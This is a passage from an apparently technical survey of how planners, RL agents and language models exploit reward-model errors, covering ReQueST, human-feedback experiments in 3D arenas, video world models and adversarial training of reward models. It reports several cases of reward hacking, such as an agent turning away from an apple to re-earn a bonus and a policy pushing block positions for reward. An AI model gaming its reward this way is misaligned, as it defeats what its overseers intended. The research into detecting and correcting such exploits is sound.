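Their argument therefore fits agents that learn from real outcomes better than agents trained in imagination. A Dreamer policy learns largely from predicted rewards, so it can learn the reward model's errors even though it doesn't search when it acts. If the reward model overrates blue diamonds, for example, training may give the policy a general preference for blue. In a new environment with a bucket of blue paint, the policy might paint its diamonds blue.

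### Limiting the search

Both sides can accept that an agent needs a very robust value function if it scores every possible future and picks the best. They disagree about agents that search less widely.

Suppose we want a picture that a face classifier scores highly. If we adjust the pixels freely to raise the score, the result may look nothing like a face. If we instead draw 10,000 pictures from a network trained to produce realistic faces and keep the five with the highest scores, we will probably get five faces. That network rarely produces the strange images that would fool the classifier.

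A planner can be limited in the same way if its candidate plans come from a model of sensible behaviour. Dreamer 4's penalty for departing from human play has a similar purpose. But drawing more samples, or training the generator to raise the classifier's score, can bring the strange images back.

Considering only two or three plans doesn't guarantee safety either, because those plans may already be the product of a long search. If training has repeatedly adjusted the plan generator towards higher scores, the planner may need very little search when it acts. Removing every plan that might fool the reward model requires knowing which plans those are, which is much of the original problem.

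### Optimising evaluations

Another objection is to the goal that designers give the planner. Suppose one part of a system, the actor, proposes plans, and another part, the grader, predicts how many diamonds each plan will produce. If training makes the actor optimise only for high grades, it will choose a plan that fools the grader over one that makes more diamonds. Making the actor optimise for grades more reliably would make this worse.

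An agent that cares about diamonds can also use a grader, but it treats the grades as evidence. If it expects a plan to get a high grade by misleading the grader, it has a reason to reject the plan. Similarly, a person who wants to have fun at the weekend would not choose a plan merely because reading it convinces them they will have fun.

Such an agent might also avoid searching all possible plans. It could predict that the top-scoring plan would probably fool its grader, and use a safer method because it wants actual diamonds. By contrast, designers of an agent that maximises grades have to protect the grader from the agent's own search.

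Opponents of this argument reply that it moves the difficulty to a different part of the agent. The designers still have to train the agent to care about diamonds and to recognise misleading plans. The agent might see a clever way to get what it values in a plan that the designers regard as a trick. An error in the agent's own concept of a diamond could therefore cause the same failure as an error in a separate grader.

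The argument applies directly to PlaNet, which chooses actions only by their predicted reward. It has no separate information that the wardrobe is a bad place to be, so it has nothing to check a predicted reward of 100 against. Adding an uncertainty penalty or planning for the worst case would change the score it maximises, but it would still choose actions only by that score.

### Incoherent plans and competent ones

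Another reply is that exploiting a noisy reward model limits the damage an agent can do. If a plan scores highly because of random errors, the resulting actions will probably look confused, and they won't coherently pursue some other goal. Stronger search eventually fits the reward model's noise, so on this view a bad reward model limits how effectively the agent can act.

The Doom results support this. The controllers trained at low temperatures learned to rely on a world where monsters don't shoot, so they did no better than random play in the real game.

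The wardrobe robot fails differently. Its world model is perfect, so it can plan an efficient route, open the door and park exactly where it intended. Its reward error is consistent, which gives it a stable goal. Liemonds would cause the same problem on a larger scale, since an agent can become very good at making them.

The kind of error a planner exploits therefore determines whether its behaviour is incoherent. A plan that relies on an error in the world model may fail when the agent tries it. If only the reward is wrong, a more accurate world model makes the agent better at reaching the wrong state.

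### How to test the two views

Researchers could plant a known flaw and see which agents exploit it. They could simulate the flat from the wardrobe example, give every agent an accurate world model, and keep all the agents away from the wardrobe during training. The reward model or value function would overrate the wardrobe but correctly score another unfamiliar corner at the same distance.

They would compare three agents:

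- one that searches for the highest predicted reward each time it acts;
- one whose policy trains on predicted rewards in imagined rollouts;
- one that learns from real rewards and uses a planner to reach goals it chooses itself.

If the adversary view is right, all three agents will choose the wardrobe more often as they get better at finding plans, and more often than the other corner. The critics expect this of the first agent, and the Doom case suggests it for the second, so the third agent's behavior distinguishes the two views. If it can drive to the wardrobe when told to but doesn't choose to go there as its planning improves, the critics are right about agents of this kind. Telling it to drive there rules out the possibility that it avoids the wardrobe only because it can't plan the route.

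The researchers should then correct the error, retrain the agents and move them to a new flat with new errors. If the third agent starts exploiting these, it behaved well in the first flat only because there was no flaw there worth exploiting, as defenders of the adversary view suspect. Repeating the test with small random reward errors instead of one large consistent error would show whether exploitation produces confused behaviour or efficient travel to the wrong place.

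The simulator can also record how many harmful actions the agent takes before retraining corrects an error. A low average would be reassuring for errors like the wardrobe. But if a plan does irreversible harm the first time the agent carries it out, the relevant measure is whether the agent ever does so.

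## ReQueST: asking people to label imagined behaviour

To prevent irreversible harm, somebody has to find the reward model's errors before the planner acts on them. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) proposed a method for this called ReQueST, short for "reward query synthesis via trajectory optimisation". It searches a world model for rollouts likely to expose the errors, asks a person to label those rollouts, and lets the agent act only when the person is satisfied.

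Reddy and colleagues designed ReQueST for safe exploration, which means training an agent without letting it enter dangerous states. If people give feedback only on what an agent has done, a driving agent has to enter a ditch before anyone can label that state unsafe. A ReQueST agent starts with no information about how its environment works or which states are unsafe, but a person can recognise an unsafe state in an imagined rollout.

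### The training loop

The method has seven steps:

1. Record behaviour in the real environment, such as random movements or careful driving by an expert. The recordings need no reward labels.
2. Train a world model on the recordings, along with a model that generates plausible starting states.
3. Train an ensemble of reward models on whatever labels exist so far.
4. Search for imagined rollouts that are likely to be informative.
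5. Show them to a person, who labels each step as good, unsafe or neutral.
6. Retrain the reward models on the enlarged set of labels, and repeat the search and the labelling until the person accepts the predictions.
7. Deploy a planner that uses the world model and the reward models to choose actions.

Before the last step, only the recording takes place in the real environment. Careful driving keeps it fairly safe, but random movements may not.

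Unlike Dreamer's reward model, the ensemble trains on imagined states, which are also the states the planner will score. Talvitie's method needs a real rollout alongside the imagined one, but ReQueST does not, because a person labels the imagined states directly.

### Four ways to choose a rollout

Random imagined rollouts would mostly show the person ordinary behaviour. ReQueST instead looks for the rollout τ that maximises

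J(τ) + λ log p(τ),

where J(τ) measures how informative a label would be, p(τ) is the probability of the rollout according to the world model, and λ sets the balance between them. The models are neural networks, so a computer can calculate how a small change to the rollout would change this score. It makes many such changes, each in the direction that raises the score.

J has four versions. One adds up the predicted rewards, averaged over the ensemble:

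J₊(τ) = Σ r̂(s, a, s′)

One of ReQueST's searches looks for imagined behaviour with high predicted reward. A planner also maximises predicted reward, so this search tends to find the behaviour that a planner would choose. If the person labels that behaviour as neutral or unsafe, the search has found an exploit of the reward model before deployment.

The opposite search minimises predicted reward:

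J₋(τ) = −Σ r̂(s, a, s′)

Labelling imagined behaviour adds crashes and other hazards to the training data, which recordings of careful behaviour rarely contain. It can also reveal good states that a planner would avoid because the reward model wrongly rates them as bad.

A third version looks for disagreement within the ensemble:

J_u(τ) = Σ (1/m) Σᵢ KL(pᵢ ‖ p̄)

Here pᵢ is the set of probabilities that member i assigns to the possible labels, p̄ is the average over all m members, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. With two members, if one gives a state a 90 per cent chance of being unsafe and the other gives it 10 per cent, their disagreement is about 0.37. If both give it 90 per cent, the disagreement is zero, whether or not they are right. This search finds states where the labels so far don't determine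 the answer and the members have generalised from them differently.

The last version rewards novelty:

J_n(τ) = −(1/|D|) Σ exp(−d(τ, τ′))

The sum runs over the set D of labelled rollouts, and d is the distance between two rollouts. The score is lowest for a rollout that closely resembles the labelled ones. Novelty ignores the predicted rewards, so it can lead to states where every reward model is confidently wrong. It can also waste the person's time on unfamiliar but irrelevant states.

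DeepMind's *Learning human objectives by evaluating hypothetical behaviours* (2019), a summary of the research, describes how a racing car behaved in each of the four searches after the reward models were trained. In the search for high predicted reward, the car drove along the road and took a bend. In the search for low predicted reward, it left the road as quickly as possible. In the search for disagreement, it went to the edge of the road and slowed down, and in the search for novelty, it stood still.

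### Keeping the rollouts plausible

The term λ log p(τ) lowers the score of rollouts that are unlikely under the world model. The search can adjust the imagined states as well as the actions, so without this term it could produce a rollout with a car on the road at one step and in a lake at the next.

Suppose one rollout has a predicted reward of 5 and a probability of 1 in 10, and another has a predicted reward of 8 and a probability of 1 in 10,000. With λ = 0, the search picks the second. With λ = 1, the scores are 5 − 2.3 = 2.7 and 8 − 9.2 = −1.2, so it picks the first. The choice changes at λ ≈ 0.43.

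A very large λ would restrict the search to common behaviour, and labelling that behaviour improves the reward models little. Reddy and colleagues tried a range of values of λ and found that the best balance between realistic and informative rollouts depended on the task.

Here, a state is plausible if it is likely under the world model, which may be wrong. An impossible state that the model often generates will therefore count as plausible. Asking people to label such a state can be useful, since the planner will reach the same state when it simulates the future.

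### A wardrobe that every reward model overrates

The robot vacuum cleaner from the wardrobe example now has an ensemble of three reward models. The table shows their predictions for five places, and the gap between the highest and lowest prediction for each place as a simple measure of disagreement.

| Place | Three predictions | Average | Gap | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty carpet | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
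| Under the sofa | −0.5, 0.2, 0.9 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Wardrobe | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Top of the stairs | −0.6, −0.5, −0.4 | −0.5 | 0.2 | −1 |
| Balcony | 0.3, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −1 |

The imagined trajectories on which the three reward models disagree most lead under the sofa. Searching for disagreement therefore does not target the wardrobe, where the models all make the same mistake. The trajectories with the highest predicted reward do lead to the wardrobe, and the person's label corrects the error that would have misled the planner. Those with the lowest predicted reward lead to the top of the stairs, which the person labels as more dangerous than the models predicted.

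None of these searches chooses the balcony, because all three models agree about it and their prediction is neither the highest nor the lowest. Once the prediction for the wardrobe has been corrected, the search for high reward chooses the carpet, which really is the best place, and may keep returning there. A search for novelty would eventually reach the balcony if the balcony looks different from the rooms in the labelled rollouts.

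As long as the robot can get to the carpet, the error about the balcony may do no harm. But if the robot starts in a bedroom that opens only onto the balcony, the balcony has the highest predicted reward of the places it can reach. A search that started from that bedroom would have found the error, so the model of starting states affects which errors the search can find.

### Tests with simulated users

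In the original experiments the user was a program that labelled rollouts according to the true reward. One task was to move across a square to a goal region while avoiding a trap. The agent started in the lower left corner during training but in the upper right corner, close to the trap, during testing.

Reddy and colleagues compared ReQueST with methods adapted from earlier work, which collect data by running an agent in the training environment. According to DeepMind, such an agent quickly finds the goal and stops exploring, so its reward model never learns about the trap in the far corner and is also wrong about how far the goal region extends. ReQueST could generate imagined states in and around the trap for people to label.

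In the test environment, the ReQueST agent never entered the trap and succeeded significantly more often than the comparison agents. DeepMind also reports that ReQueST can correct reward hacking before deployment.

The other main task was Car Racing, a game in which the agent sees images of a track and has to reach new patches of road without driving on the grass. ReQueST did significantly better than the comparison methods on both tasks.

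The researchers removed some of the four searches in an ablation and found no universal ranking, because how much each search helped depended on the task and on how many labels the reward models already had. One would expect this, since disagreement between the reward models is informative while they still generalise differently where labels are missing, and less informative once they share their remaining errors.

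The labels in these experiments came from a program with access to the true reward, without the carelessness or fatigue of a person. The experiments therefore left open whether people could provide the labels. They also left open whether a world model could produce pictures of a more complex environment that people could judge.

### Apples, cliffs and human contractors

Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022) studied both questions in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*. Their agent sees a simulated arena in the first person and has to eat three apples by moving close to them. Two are in the open, and the third is behind a gate that opens when the agent steps on a button.

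One version of the arena has no walls, so the agent can fall off the edge. In another, two red blocks stand near the button, and touching them counts as unsafe. Each version comes in three sizes, with the dangers further away in the larger arenas.

Twenty contractors spent eight hours each exploring the arenas, with instructions to go everywhere and avoid danger. They produced about 15,000 recordings, or 10 million frames, for the world model. Other contractors then drew reward sketches for imagined rollouts. A sketch is a curve, drawn with the mouse under a short video, that gives a reward between −1 and 1 at every moment. The curve rises as the agent approaches an apple and drops to −1 as soon as the agent gets too close to an edge or a block.

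The feedback took only ten hours in total. The initial reward model learned from 500 sketches of random rollouts. The researchers then generated 100 rollouts with high predicted reward and 100 with low predicted reward, collected sketches of them, and retrained the model. They did not use the searches for disagreement or novelty.

For comparison, they trained R2D2, an agent that learns by trial and error without a world model. It received the true reward of 1 for each apple and a penalty of 1 for each fall.

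| Agent in the cliff arena | Apples eaten, out of 3 |
|---|---|
| Random movement | about 1 |
| ReQueST | about 2 |
| R2D2 | 3 |

R2D2 collected the most apples, but even in its best case it fell more than 900 times before it learned to avoid the edge. Training with ReQueST involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls, all of them slips by contractors during the recordings. The random agent fell in about half of its test episodes.

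In the arena with the blocks, ReQueST was the only agent that could do the task. R2D2 read its reward from the distance between the blocks, and it learned to push them as far apart as possible. Its reward then stayed high until the end of the episode, whatever it did about the apples. The ReQueST agent got its reward from a model that had learned from people's sketches, so moving the blocks could not raise its reward. It still touched the blocks fairly often in the smaller arenas, where they were hard to avoid.

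Rahtz and colleagues also removed every recording that contained an unsafe state, trained a new world model and collected new sketches. The agent's safety did not change significantly. Contractors had marked positions near the edge as bad, so training the reward model probably did not require examples of falls.

Detailed feedback mattered more. When contractors only labelled moments as good, unsafe or neutral, the agent ate barely one apple, partly because only about 10 of the 500 random rollouts showed an apple being eaten. With reward sketches, the reward model could learn from every approach to an apple.

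### What the 3D results leave open

No comparison agent learned from random rollouts instead of the 200 that the search produced, so the experiments show that the whole method works in these arenas but not how much of its safety is due to the search. The benefit of more sketches appeared to level off at roughly 250, counting both kinds.

The planner's search was also limited. It compared 128 action sequences at a time, each of which turned in one direction for a while and then went straight. PlaNet's search is much larger and can adjust every action in a sequence. A more thorough planner might have found errors that this one missed.

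The agent did find one exploit. An agent that maximised the sketched reward would stand next to an apple without eating it, so Rahtz and colleagues added a bonus of 100 points. The agent earned the bonus when the predicted reward rose to at least 0.7 and then dropped to 0.1 or lower within 15 steps, which was supposed to mean that an apple had just disappeared. Sometimes the agent walked up to an apple, turned sharply until the apple was out of view, and then turned back to earn the bonus again.

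The search for high-reward rollouts maximised the reward model's output without the bonus, so it did not target this behaviour. To find what a planner will exploit, a search has to maximise the same score as the planner, including any hand-written parts.

The researchers also had trouble telling when the reward model was ready. Its error on held-out sketches correlated poorly with the agent's performance, in line with the objective mismatch that Lambert and colleagues described. The researchers ended up choosing the reward model's settings by testing agents in the actual arena. They acknowledge that this would not be an option in the real world, where the method is meant to avoid such tests.

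### Hazards the world model cannot show

A person can label only what appears in a rollout. If the recordings from Lavaland contain no lava, the world model will not generate any, so searching its rollouts will never produce a label for lava.

The cliff was easier because the danger begins gradually. An agent near an edge looks much like an agent about to fall, and safe recordings can include many such views. Rahtz and colleagues give the harder case of carrying a porcelain cup over a stone floor. The cup is safe until the grip opens, so recordings of successful carrying contain nothing that resembles the accident. Rahtz and colleagues suggest recording what happens when plastic cups are dropped and hoping that the world model generalises to porcelain.

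The world model can put even familiar objects in the wrong place. In the arena with blocks, the agent always started facing the centre, because otherwise the model might generate blocks in arbitrary positions. In longer rollouts, apples sometimes flickered in and out or the whole scene broke down into patches of colour, and the predicted rewards fluctuated with the images.

The world model's error fell smoothly with more recordings, but some of these faults remained in a model trained on 100,000. Rahtz and colleagues suspected that their network design was the main limitation by then. Video models have since become much better, but realistic footage can still be wrong. *RoboTrustBench* (2026), a benchmark for generated robot videos, scores visual quality separately from whether objects interact plausibly and whether the robot follows its instruction, with human ratings as the main reference.

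### Judging a synthetic video

The labels also have to be right. Rahtz and colleagues told contractors to draw a reward of 0 whenever the picture became too blurred to interpret. This is sensible when the blur is random, but if the world model tends to produce blur near a hazard, the reward model will learn that approaching the hazard is neutral.

A clear picture can also mislead a careful labeller. For example, a person would probably label Talvitie's picture of a ball on the rim as a miss, and the planner would then never throw the ball.

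*Trusting Imagined Futures* (Kong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much information is lost when a judge sees imagined video. The judge, a reward model rather than a person, had to pick the best of five short robot movements using the first camera image, the instruction and the planned actions, with or without a video.

| Additional input | Best movement picked |
|---|---|
| No video | 29.95 per cent |
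| Imagined video | 33.07 per cent |
| Video of the real execution | 50.52 per cent |

Imagined video gave only a small part of the benefit of real video. People might do better or worse than this model, but they can't recover details the world model left out, such as whether a grip is firm.

Kong and colleagues added an auditor, a second model that learns from pairs of imagined and real executions to predict when the reward model is likely to overrate a movement. They used it to choose training examples for a robot policy, which then succeeded in 76.25 per cent of simulated tests, 1.47 percentage points more than without the auditor. The auditor needs real executions of bad movements, which ReQueST is designed to avoid, so it suits simulators or tasks where failure has minor consequences.

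Rahtz and colleagues raise the more general worry that a capable agent might tamper with something in a way that people do not recognise even in a perfect video. The human label could then be wrong even if the search showed the right rollout to the right person.

### Playing inside the world model

In ReQueST, the person waits while the computer optimises each batch of rollouts. *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues, 2026) removes that step. In its method, DROPJ, a person plays inside the world model for a few minutes with the arrow keys and deliberately visits unsafe states. The program cuts the recordings into short clips, shows them in pairs, and asks which clip is better and whether safety was the reason.

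The training label depends on the reason for the person's choice. The reward model predicts the probability that the person prefers clip A to clip B from the difference between the clips' total rewards. For an ordinary preference for A, the label might be a probability of 0.75, which the model matches when A's total is higher by log 3, or about 1.1. For a preference based on safety, the label is 1, and training keeps pushing the two totals apart. If both clips are unsafe, the label is 0.5, so a clip of a car brushing the grass can end up with the same total as a clip of a car driving across it.

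Kazantzidis and colleagues tested DROPJ with real users on Car Racing and on a harder version with potholes and other cars. They could not replace the users with the game's own reward function, which does not apply to states generated by the world model. They report that letting people play required much less computation than other ways of generating rollouts and sometimes led to better driving. Giving safety reasons could make the agent safer but occasionally reduced its performance.

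However, people play before the reward model exists, so they aren't looking for its particular mistakes. A player can anticipate that the car should not hit a pothole, but is unlikely to guess that the trained model will predict too much reward in some unusual part of the track. ReQueST's search for high predicted reward is meant to find such errors. Researchers could combine the two approaches by letting people play first and running the search afterwards.

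DROPJ still needs to depict hazards. Kazantzidis and colleagues write that the world model's training data should include past failures or controlled unsafe runs, such as a vehicle stopping gently against foam barriers.

### Searching modern video models for failures

Recent work on robots uses large video models to look for dangerous behaviour, mostly to test policies rather than to train reward models. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) edits hazards into camera images and then generates video of what the robot would do. In one scene, a person's hand is near a red block and the robot is told to grab the block quickly. In the generated video, the robot reaches for the block and touches the hand. When the researchers rebuilt such scenes with real props, the robot showed the unsafe behaviour that the video model had predicted.

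*StressDream* (Seo, Veer and colleagues, 2026) searches more actively. Its video model turns random noise into a possible future for a given plan. If the plan is to drop an open bag from high above a table, the contents might spill, but a few random videos could all show the bag landing neatly. StressDream keeps the plan fixed and adjusts the noise until the video shows a specified failure, such as a spill. ReQueST instead varies the agent's behaviour to find what the reward model gets wrong.

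A vision-language model takes the place of the human judge. It looks at the video and answers whether the failure occurs, and the search maximises

log p(yes) − log p(no) + a plausibility term.

For one of the video models, the noise consists of about a million numbers drawn from a normal distribution. The most probable combination is all zeros, but a random draw almost never comes close to it. The length of a draw, which is the square root of the sum of the squared numbers, is nearly always about 1,000. StressDream's plausibility term therefore penalises noise with an unusual length or with patterns that random noise would not contain, rather than simply favouring the most probable noise.

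This search raised the share of serious outcomes that the tests detected from 54 to 94 per cent. Using the results to favour plans without plausible failures raised a robot policy's success rate from 39 to 71 per cent.

The vision-language model is learned and makes errors, so adjusting a million numbers to get a "yes" from it could produce a video that it wrongly judges to show a spill. Seo and colleagues checked, in a small simulated driving task with known dynamics, that the search produced failures only where failures were possible, but they used a numerical safety score instead of the vision-language model.

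## Retraining on discovered exploits in language and robot systems

Developers often train language models to write answers that a reward model scores highly, so language models can also exploit that model's errors. One remedy is to run the search, collect the failures that the reward model scored highly, and retrain it on them. Researchers have tried versions of this with language models and with robots that learn in generated video.

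### Reward models that agree on test data

A language reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number. It usually learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, each marked with the answer a person preferred. The standard assumption is that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward. Rewards of 2 for A and 1 for B give a probability of 73 per cent, and so do rewards of 12 and 11. The data therefore leave a separate constant undetermined for every prompt, as Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues point out in *Helping or Herding?* (2023).

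The constant makes no difference when one reward model chooses between answers to one prompt. But it can distort an ensemble that scores each answer by the lowest reward any member gives it, just as an irrelevant constant could distort worst-case planning in Lavaland. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty that keeps the sum of the two rewards in each pair close to zero.

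A larger ambiguity is which features of an answer earn the reward. To measure it, the researchers pretrained five language models that differed only in their random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text each model reads. From each they trained five reward models, making 25 for each of three tasks: summarising Reddit posts, answering helpfully, and summarising documents without factual errors. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on test data. For Reddit summaries, models of the largest of three sizes averaged 71.4 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points.

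### Choosing the best of n answers

The reward models diverged once they were used to select answers. In best-of-n selection, a language model writes n answers to a prompt and the program returns the one with the highest reward. This resembles the first round of PlaNet's search, but best-of-n needs no world model, because the result of writing a word is the text so far plus that word. If it returns a bad answer when one of the n was good, the error comes from the reward model.

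Suppose one answer in 100 has a flaw that makes the reward model score it above every sound answer. The highest-scoring of 16 sampled answers then has the flaw 15 per cent of the time, and the highest-scoring of 64 has it 47 per cent. Even this simple search therefore creates what Eisenstein, Berant and colleagues, in *Reward Model Underspecification in Language Model Alignment*, call a "semi-adversarial dynamic" between the language model and the reward model.

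When one of the 25 reward models selected an answer, models from other pretraining runs gave that answer a much lower reward than the selecting model did. Models from the same pretraining run also overrated it, though less than the selecting model. On both the Reddit and the helpfulness task, two reward models from different pretraining runs chose different answers from a set of 16 more than half the time. Using larger reward models did not eliminate these differences.

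Reinforcement learning optimizes the reward more strongly than best-of-n because it keeps adjusting the language model towards higher rewards. In some of Eisenstein and colleagues' runs, the answers' scores from a larger reward model fell while the training reward was still rising. This happened most often with single reward models and least often with ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs. These ensembles also improved best-of-n. On Reddit posts, summaries chosen by an ensemble beat ordinary summaries 90 per cent of the time, compared with 85.3 per cent for those chosen by the average single model.

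The ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. About 8 per cent of the answers in the helpfulness data contained lists, but after training against an ensemble, about half of the model's answers did. Reddit summaries doubled in length. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries that left out numbers, presumably because a summary with fewer claims has fewer chances to be wrong. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later work that either reduces the computation ensembles need by sharing most of a network between members, or averages the members' weights into one model.

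### Searching for answers that divide two reward models

An ensemble can also help find training examples. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to train a separate language model, the adversary, to write answers on which two reward models disagree. One of the two, the target model, has to score the answer above an ordinary one, while the other has to score it very low. The method, Adv-RM, then keeps only the answers with unusually large disagreement.

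The researchers chose extreme cases because small disagreements barely predict quality. In a synthetic test, they used a large reward model in place of human judgement so that they could measure the "true" quality of every answer. The correlation between disagreement and quality was −0.05 among ordinary answers and −0.70 among the adversary's answers. A penalty on disagreement during ordinary training, like the one in MOPO, would therefore mostly add noise here, although very large disagreement strongly suggests a bad answer.

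The search also worked on three large published reward models. Four people compared answers without knowing which method had produced them. The table shows how often they preferred the answer that the target model had scored lower. The last column shows the results for a language model that was simply trained against the target for three times the usual number of steps.

| Target reward model | Adv-RM | Replacing words with synonyms | Longer ordinary training |
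|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27 billion parameters | 100 per cent | 20 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70 billion | 83 per cent | 13 per cent | 24 per cent |
| Nemotron-4, 340 billion | 79 per cent | 18 per cent | 18 per cent |

One reward model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, another to long answers with nonsense in the middle, and the third to answers without punctuation. Exploits of the Skywork model worked only weakly on the others, and exploits of one Nemotron model did not work on the other Nemotron model. Automatic judges were less reliable than people. For the 70-billion-parameter model, one language-model judge confirmed 71 per cent of the exploits and another only 24 per cent, perhaps because the exploits worked on the judges too.

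### Turning exploits into training pairs

Adv-RM pairs each discovered answer with an ordinary answer to the same prompt and labels the ordinary one as preferred. If the target model gives the discovered answer a reward of 3 and the ordinary one a reward of 1, those rewards imply only a 12 per cent probability that the ordinary answer is preferred. Training on the pair raises that probability by lowering the discovered answer's reward relative to the ordinary one's. The pairs need no human labels, because the method treats the second reward model's low score for the discovered answer as evidence that the answer is bad.

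Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 such pairs to the original human data, trained a new reward model from scratch, and repeated the search on the new model. After two rounds, the search no longer succeeded.

They then tested how long a language model could train against the improved reward model before its answers got worse. In the synthetic test, results with an ordinary reward model peaked after 50 steps and then declined, while the decline with Adv-RM was minimal. With human preference data, Adv-RM kept the language model better than its starting point for two to three times as many steps as an ordinary reward model did. These results depend on other models' scores of the answers, and those models may also miss some flaws.

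Adv-RM did at least as well as two kinds of ensemble, one that averaged its members' rewards and one that also subtracted their standard deviation. The closest competitor, RRM, adds training pairs in which the rejected answer comes from a different prompt. It needs no adversary, and developers could combine it with Adv-RM. Training was much steadier with Adv-RM than with RRM, which suggests that searching for bad answers helps more than picking unsuitable ones at random.

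Adversarial training raised accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, only from 83.3 to 84.0 per cent. A developer who looked at that score alone would have missed most of the improvement.

### Limits of labels from a second model

The second reward model can expose only errors it does not share. If both models overrate lists, for example, the retrained model will still overrate them. In the synthetic test, the two models came from the same pretrained model and were trained on the same data in a different order, so a second model with different pretraining would probably expose more errors.

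The assumed label can also be wrong. If the adversary writes an unusual but excellent answer and the second model scores it low for being unusual, the new pair teaches the target to reject it. People disagreed with the assumed label, or saw no difference, for about a fifth of the answers found against the 340-billion-parameter model.

About 1,000 pairs gave the best results, and adding more made the trained language model worse. Bukharin and colleagues suspect that the adversary's answers are too similar to one another, so the reward model overfits to them. The method took 672 hours of processor time, compared with 224 for the standard procedure, mainly because each round requires training an adversary.

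### Robots that practise in generated video

A robot can get better labels by carrying out its plan and seeing whether it works. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training a robot's policy in a video world model and correcting that model with real attempts. The policy is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns a camera image and a written instruction into movements.

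Video world models often show a grasp succeeding when the gripper would narrowly miss. Liu and colleagues attribute this partly to training data, since most robot recordings show successes. They therefore also collected near misses, in which a small position error makes the attempt fail. Their general training set contained 35,000 recordings of 23 simulated tasks. For each new task, they added about 50 successes and 50 failures.

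Their world model predicts the next 24 frames from the planned movements. A small added network serves as the reward model, using the world model's internal representation to predict whether the task has succeeded. The researchers train the two together. The table shows how often the generated video ended in the correct outcome when they removed one ingredient.

| World model | Simulated task 1 | Simulated task 2 | Real robot task |
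|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 92 per cent | 90 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Without near misses | 60 per cent | 66 per cent | 54 per cent |
| Without the success predictor | 68 per cent | 70 per cent | 80 per cent |

Learning to predict success therefore made the video itself more accurate. In DreamerV3, by contrast, performance depended mainly on the image errors. The results may differ because a near miss and a success look almost the same on screen, so image error alone does little to train the model to distinguish them.

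The policy practises entirely in generated video, starting from one real image. It then attempts the task on the real robot, and the researchers add the successes and near misses to the data before starting a second round. The two tasks were putting a cup on a plate and pushing a cube into a dustpan.

| Policy | Cup | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 13.3 per cent | 26.7 per cent |
| After one round | 36.7 per cent | 40.0 per cent |
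| After two rounds | 50.0 per cent | 53.3 per cent |

The policy from the first round had learned an exploit. It sometimes moved the gripper in front of the cube, where it could not push the cube into the dustpan, because the world model mispredicted the result. Once the real attempts were in the training data, the new world model handled such cases better and the new policy pushed more accurately.

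Liu and colleagues restarted the policy from its imitation-only version in each round, so the second-round gain did not come from a longer total training run. But the second world model had more data of every kind, so the experiment does not isolate the contribution of the exploits. With only 30 attempts per task, the cube result's rise from 12 successes to 16 between the rounds could easily be chance. The cup result's rise from 4 to 15 over both rounds is much harder to attribute to chance.

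The robot had to perform the exploit in reality before anyone could correct it, whereas ReQueST is designed to find such errors beforehand. Performing the exploit does little harm when the objects are a cube and a dustpan. The method is also suited only to short tasks for now, because the generated video deteriorates badly after about 300 frames.

### Videos that score well while the task fails

The world model can itself exploit a reward model if reinforcement learning trains it to produce better videos. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Reward as an Agent for Embodied World Models*, trained video models of robots against two existing reward models for generated video. The rewards moved within a narrow range, the videos hardly improved, and some videos scored well for the wrong reasons. The researchers describe four patterns:

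- blur, shadow or an obstacle hides a physical mistake;
- the robot barely moves, which avoids visible mistakes;
- the background becomes simpler and so easier to draw;
- the video appears to follow the instruction but breaks physical laws.

The reward model gave one video of the first kind 0.79 out of 1 for visual quality but only 0.35 for matching the instruction. Part of the problem therefore lies in how a developer combines the scores, because a high visual score can offset a low instruction score.

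Li and colleagues replaced the single score with a procedure. A multimodal model first describes 32 frames without access to the instruction, which makes it less likely to report what the robot was supposed to do. It separately lists what the instruction requires, then compares the two. It checks doubtful points against enlarged frames and the output of a motion tracker. Fixed rules turn its findings into marks for the task (T), physical plausibility (P) and visual quality (V), and combine them as

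(0.7T + 0.2P + 0.1V)(0.5 + 0.5P).

Suppose a robot stands still in a clear, physically plausible video, so that T = 0, P = 1 and V = 1, and the formula gives 0.30. A robot that does part of the task with major physical defects has T = 0.45, P = 0.25 and V = 1, and gets 0.29. Reinforcement learning on these rewards would favour standing still. A final rule, the failure gate, therefore sets the reward to zero if the evidence shows that the task failed or if the essential part is not visible.

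Li and colleagues tested the procedure on 80 selected clips with two multimodal models, Doubao 2.1 Pro and Qwen Flash. Of these clips, 57 showed failures, 3 hid the essential part and 20 showed some progress. The table shows how many of the 60 clips without visible progress received a positive reward.

| Reward | Doubao | Qwen Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Multimodal model scores the video directly | 50 | 57 |
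| Procedure without the failure gate | 48 | 51 |
| Complete procedure | 0 | 3 |

The two existing reward models gave positive rewards to all 60. That count somewhat overstates the problem, because training subtracts the average reward of videos made from the same prompt, so a positive reward for a failure does no harm if every success scores higher. But the formula without the gate can still score a failure above partial progress, and subtracting the average does not fix that.

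Li and colleagues developed the procedure over 16 versions using these same clips, so it was in effect tuned to the exploits in the test. The reference labels came from automatic systems, not people. When the researchers used the procedure for training, along with a method that makes the generated movements more varied, three video models gained 0.8 to 3.1 points on questions about whether the video showed the right events. They did not test whether the improved videos help control a robot.

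### Perturbing a world model's inputs

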